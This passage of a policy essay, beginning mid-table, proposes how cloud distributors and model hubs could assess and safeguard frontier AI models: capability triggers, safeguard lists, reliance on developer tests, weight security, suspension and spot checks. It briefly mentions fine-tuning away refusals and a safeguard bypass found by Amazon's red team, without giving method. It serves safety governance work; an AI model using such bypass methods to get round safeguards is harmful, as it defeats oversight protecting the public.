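| Scope: models the company trains or heavily fine-tunes | Every model on the platform, with duties that depend on the form of distribution | Proposal only: NIST's draft divides duties by role |
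| Triggers: stages of training, deployment, and repeat tests every six months | First listing, a new version, a new way of using the model, or a serious report about it | Only for a company's own models: Microsoft reassesses one if it opens it to fine-tuning |
| Thresholds: levels of ability that call for extra safeguards | Lists of safeguards without which the distributor will not offer a model of a given ability | In part: AWS blocks customers who refuse monitoring of Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic set the condition |
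| Reliance: not needed, since the developer has its own results | Accept the developer's result only for the same version and settings, with published results and an outside tester | No distributor has published conditions; the EU's code has a similar rule for developers |
| Tests: a serious effort to bring out dangerous abilities | Run or commission a test wherever reliance fails | In part: Microsoft attacked Grok 4 before selling it, but published nothing on weapons or hacking ability |
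| Safeguards: enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level | At least as strong as on the developer's own service | For some models, such as Fable 5 on Bedrock; no general promise |
| Security: stronger protection of the weights as risk rises | The protection that the developer's threshold calls for, wherever the distributor stores a copy | Hyperscalers protect hosted weights, but publish no link to partners' thresholds |
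| Halting: a pause if safeguards fail | Report the failure to the developer, then restrict or suspend the model if no fix arrives by a deadline | Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5; no distributor has published a deadline |
| Decision: senior executives | Executives outside cloud sales, with outside review for companies the distributor invests in | The former joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI came closest |
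| Publication: test results and the model's risk rating | Whose tests the distributor relied on, the safeguards in place, and any refusals or exceptions | In part: Microsoft publishes safety scores for some partner models |

### Which models, and when

The scope has to include every model, because otherwise models from developers without a framework would not be covered by any, but the distributor need not do equal work for each. All ten clauses would apply to a model that the distributor runs as a managed service. For a model the developer runs, such as Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the distributor could write the safeguards into its contract and check the results. On bare servers, the cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, so it can do little beyond checking who the customer is and closing the account after abuse.

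A screen that takes little work, like Microsoft's, would separate the few powerful models from the hundreds of small ones. The distributor's advertising is another clue to which models are powerful. When AWS added six open-weight models in February 2026, it promised customers "frontier-class performance". A company that advertises a model that way can hardly argue that it is too weak to need screening.

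The trigger a distributor is most likely to overlook is a new way of using a model it already sells. Microsoft treats letting customers fine-tune one of its own models as a change big enough to require a new assessment for dangerous capabilities. The same logic applies when a cloud company lets customers fine-tune a partner's model, since fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals.

Removing a restriction on who may use a model should count as a trigger too. In November 2026, Google Cloud began letting any customer deploy AlphaGenome, a model for analysing DNA, without first getting onto an approved list. AlphaGenome is Google's own model, and the restriction may have had nothing to do with safety, but the release note doesn't explain the change. Under the trigger clause, Google would have had to decide, before dropping the list, whether it was one of the model's safeguards.

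### Thresholds as lists of safeguards

Developers' frameworks contain two kinds of threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. An "acceptable deployment threshold" is the point at which safeguards are good enough to release the model despite that ability. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are of the first kind, since they describe what a model could do "absent mitigation measures".

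A distributor could leave the first kind to the developer, if the developer has a framework, and write the second kind itself. The distributor's framework would state what must be in place before it sells a model with a known ability. A version for cyberattacks might look like this.

| What the evidence shows | Conditions for offering the model |
|---|---|
| Weak results on the general screen | Standard terms of service and default filters |
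| A strong model, below every threshold | The same, plus detection of misuse spread over many requests |
| Over a cyber threshold | The same, plus cyber filters, 30 days of stored traffic, vetting of customers who want fewer restrictions, and a red-team test of the filters |
| Over a cyber threshold, in a form of distribution where those safeguards are impossible | Not offered in that form |

Outsiders could check much of this. A customer can see whether a platform requires storage of its traffic, but nobody outside the company can see how its staff decided that an uplift was not "meaningful". However, a distributor can tick every item on the list and still have safeguards that don't work. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle, which is why the third row includes a red-team test. The distributor would have to say in advance how hard the team must try and what result counts as failure.

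### When a distributor may rely on the developer

Each condition for relying on a developer's result guards against a way that result can mislead. The result has to cover the version and settings the distributor offers because safeguards can change between platforms, as they seem to have done with Grok 4. It has to be public so that customers and rival distributors can judge it. An outside tester has to be involved because the developer has an interest in passing its own test. The tester could run its own evaluation or, if the developer will not share a version without safeguards, review the records of the developer's evaluation.

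A time limit on results would also help. Microsoft repeats its screening at least every six months to account for better tools and fine-tuning methods. A distributor could likewise stop relying on a result after six months.

The conditions should apply only when a developer reports that its model is below a threshold. If the developer reports that the model is over one, the distributor can accept that at once. A developer might enjoy a reputation for building powerful models, but reporting that a model is over a threshold means extra safeguards and lost customers, so it has little reason to exaggerate.

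The closest published precedent is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign its safety chapter must have independent evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They can skip this if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. It therefore binds developers, but a distributor could borrow the idea that a company must show why it can rely on an earlier result.

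The first exemption needs a fixed reference point. Suppose a successor counts as similar if it scores no more than three points higher on a benchmark. After five successors, each compared with the one before, the newest model could score 15 points higher than the last one tested. A distributor should compare each new model with the last fully tested one. It should not copy the second exemption, because a shortage of evaluators is not evidence that a model is safe.

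Examples from other industries are less useful. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines and banks, but those companies check their own customers, so the comparison doesn't show when one company may accept another's checks.

### Safeguards, security and suspension

A distributor's promise to match the developer's safeguards would stop customers from choosing a cloud platform to get weaker monitoring. But the promise needs a minimum, because a distributor that matches a poorly protected service will be poorly protected too. The distributor should follow whichever is stricter, the developer's safeguards or its own list of minimum requirements.

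Bedrock has no such common standard. AWS stores Fable 5.1's traffic because Anthropic requires it, but it doesn't store or log prompts for Amazon's own Nova models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. The difference may be sensible because Fable is far more capable.

A distributor could adopt the security levels that developers already use for model weights. When a model poses a high risk, Microsoft requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. This includes encrypting the weights, tightly limiting access to them, and having testers try to steal them. Microsoft expects the critical level to require more, such as hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but acknowledges that these practices need further work. Amazon describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock as having "zero operator access at the chip", which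 suggests strong protection against AWS's own staff but doesn't indicate which outside attackers the system could withstand.

Each additional distributor that stores a copy of the weights creates another place to steal them from. If, for illustration, a developer and three clouds each had an independent 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3.9%. Because of this added risk, a distributor should not treat its security as a private matter.

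The best precedent for the suspension clause is what happened after Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that its AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections before the model returned. She praised Anthropic for publishing how it rates the severity of such problems and how quickly it promises to respond, calling this the "first structure" of its kind for models with cyber skills. She also wrote that AWS judged the new guardrails to keep most of the model's usefulness "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". That is very close to a threshold decision by a distributor, although AWS published no test results to support it.

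AWS did not publish its own half of the procedure. A distributor's clause would state how soon the distributor will report a weakness to the developer, how long the developer has to fix it, and what happens in the meantime. For a serious bypass, the distributor might limit the model to vetted accounts until the fix arrives. The EU's code could supply some of the deadlines. It gives developers two days to tell regulators about incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

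For the last two clauses, a distributor could use documents it already produces. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts 20 new "cards" since January for its applications and platform services. These cards explain what Microsoft is responsible for and what the customer must do. A similar card for each powerful partner model could name the version, the tests Microsoft relied on, the outside tester and the executive who approved the listing.

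### A closed model over a cyber threshold

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its framework, and the company offers the model through Azure and Bedrock. Suppose AWS applied the clauses above before listing the model on Bedrock.

1. Astra is within the scope, and the first listing is the trigger.
2. AWS accepts OpenAI's finding without a capability test of its own, because the finding is unfavourable.
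3. The third row of the cyber table applies, so AWS checks that each safeguard exists on Bedrock.
4. AWS's red team attacks the filters on Bedrock before launch.
5. AWS confirms that its protection of the weights meets the level that OpenAI's threshold calls for.
6. An executive outside cloud sales approves the listing, and AWS publishes the basis for the decision.

The third step gives a result that differs from current practice. Astra's public version meets one condition because it refuses advanced cyber requests. But for OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag. Under the illustrative list, AWS would have to store all of Astra's traffic, as it does for Fable 5.1, or not sell the model. It could also rewrite the list to accept storage of flagged traffic alone, but it would have to do so publicly and apply the same standard to the next model.

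The framework is less helpful in the fourth and fifth steps. If AWS's red team fails to get past the filters in two weeks, someone else may succeed in the third week and reach a model that OpenAI itself places at the top of its scale. Security poses a similar problem, because no company has settled what would protect a model at the critical level. METR notes that OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during the development of such a model, but AWS cannot check whether OpenAI had them.

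### A strong open-weight model without a developer framework

DeepSeek's V4 Pro would come into scope on Microsoft's platform in the same way, and its benchmark scores would easily pass the screen. Microsoft could not then rely on DeepSeek's assessment, because DeepSeek had no published framework on METR's list and there is no threshold result for Microsoft to accept. Under the framework, Microsoft would have to run its own tests.

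CAISI and AISI have already published cyber results for V4 Pro, so Microsoft should spend its money on testing for biological weapons risks, which CAISI's tests left out. It could fine-tune away the model's refusals, then test it on laboratory troubleshooting questions. Microsoft would need to consider an uplift study only if the model did about as well as experts.

If the model turned out to exceed a biological threshold, Microsoft could still offer it as a service it runs itself, filtering for pathogen-related content and storing traffic. It could not offer the model on computing capacity the customer rents unless it could make those safeguards work there.

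Capability thresholds become unclear when Microsoft has to decide what to compare the model with. If it counts only uplift beyond existing tools, as its own framework does, hosting V4 Pro adds almost none, because an attacker could download the weights. By that measure every open-weight model passes, however dangerous it is. If Microsoft instead compares the model with the tools that existed before its release, it may refuse to host something anyone can download, which would protect very few people.

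A distributor could avoid part of this problem by asking what its service adds to the public weights. It mainly adds computing power and tools for agents, which matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The framework could therefore allow V4 Pro in a chat service while keeping it out of agents that can run code on many machines at once. This compromise is defensible, but it depends on a judgment about attackers that the distributor cannot get from a benchmark or a list of safeguards.

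### Weights that a customer uploads

AWS announced in 2024 that customers could import their own models into Bedrock (SiliconANGLE, 2024). If an insurance company uploaded a model called "claims-assistant-3", AWS would not have chosen the model, might not know who trained it, and would have no developer's report to read.

The first listing is still a trigger, so AWS could ask the customer to name the base model and describe any further training. If the file exactly matches a public model, AWS can apply its existing conclusions about that model. If the customer has fine-tuned it, the file won't match, and AWS must rely on the customer's description. An honest customer will describe the model accurately, but someone who has trained a model to write malware will lie, for example by calling it an insurance claims assistant.

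AWS could run a short automatic test, since it holds the weights, but it would need the customer's permission, and the model might reveal confidential data from its training. A model that answered every question would not prove bad intent, because security companies and researchers have good reasons to remove a model's refusals. If the model runs on servers the customer rents, the cloud company could not run even this test unless the customer gave it access to the model.

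The capability clauses are therefore inconclusive for most uploads, so AWS has to rely on the clauses about use. It could run automated abuse checks, as it does for Nova models that customers deploy themselves. It could also limit how many copies of an unscreened model a customer can run until they supply evidence about the model.

Checking what customers store has a partial precedent. Heim and colleagues point out that laws already require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material. But such images are illegal in themselves, whereas a model's dangerous ability becomes visible only when someone asks the right questions.

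### What it would cost

Reliance on developers makes the framework practical. Suppose a hyperscaler adds 60 models a year that pass the general screen, and the developers of 45 of them meet the conditions for reliance. The distributor tests the other 15. If three of those do well enough to need an uplift study as large as Amazon's 800-person study of Nova 2.0 Lite, it has to recruit 2,400 people. Studies of all 60 would take 48,000. Apart from the size of Amazon's study, these numbers are also invented, but the gap would be large under any reasonable assumptions.

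The hyperscalers could probably manage the smaller figure, but lost business might cost them more. Customers had already objected to the monitoring terms for Fable 5. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* described the terms as turning Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A distributor that stores traffic for every model over a threshold will lose some customers, and its rivals will gain them unless they adopt the same rule.

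### Small distributors and download hubs

A company with 20 employees that sells access to open models can't run a biological-weapons test. NIST notes that even developers may lack the expertise, partly because governments and specialists guard the information closely. A small distributor could still screen models with public benchmarks, use the published results of larger distributors and government institutes, and refuse any model that a recognised tester has placed over a threshold. But if others did not test a model first, the distributor would have to either sell it untested or leave it to the hyperscalers. Leaving the strongest models to them would strengthen three companies that already dominate the market.

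A download hub such as Hugging Face can't filter requests, store traffic or cut off a user who already has a copy of the model. If a framework requires those safeguards for models over a threshold, the hub must refuse every such model. The developer could still publish the file on its own website the same day.

A hub might reasonably adopt a weaker rule that requires each uploader of a powerful model to publish its test results or label the model "untested". Under this rule, the hub would also remove copies modified to help with attacks. The rule would inform careful users but not stop malicious ones. By adopting it, the hub would accept that the developer of an open-weight model makes the last real decision, before the weights are public.

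### Compliance that means nothing

A distributor could comply fully with the reliance clause and learn nothing about the models it sells. It would collect a model card and note that the developer had published results and used an outside tester. The developer might have paid the tester, given it three days and chosen what it could see. The developer could then mention the distributor's approval in its marketing, so that each company cited the other's confidence in the model.

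Random checks would make this riskier for a careless developer. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI regulation had not yet developed robust spot-checking. A distributor could fully test a random one in five of the models for which it relies on the developer. If its test catches half of the developer's errors, as in the earlier worked example, it has a one-in-ten chance of catching each wrongly cleared model. Over five wrongly cleared models, the chance of catching at least one is about 41%, compared with 97% if the distributor tested them all. This would be a modest deterrent at a fifth of the cost of full testing. An outsider must choose which models are tested, because otherwise the distributor could avoid testing those from companies it has invested in.

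The framework would also need to require that published results at least identify the version tested, state whether its safeguards were on, give the scores, and list the dangers that nobody tested. xAI's model card for Grok 4 would meet most of that standard, since it described tests without safeguards and stated that xAI had not tested for radiological or nuclear abilities. Under the reliance clause, a distributor could have accepted the biology results if an outside tester had reviewed them, but it would have had to test for radiological and nuclear abilities itself or publish its reasons for selling the model without those tests.
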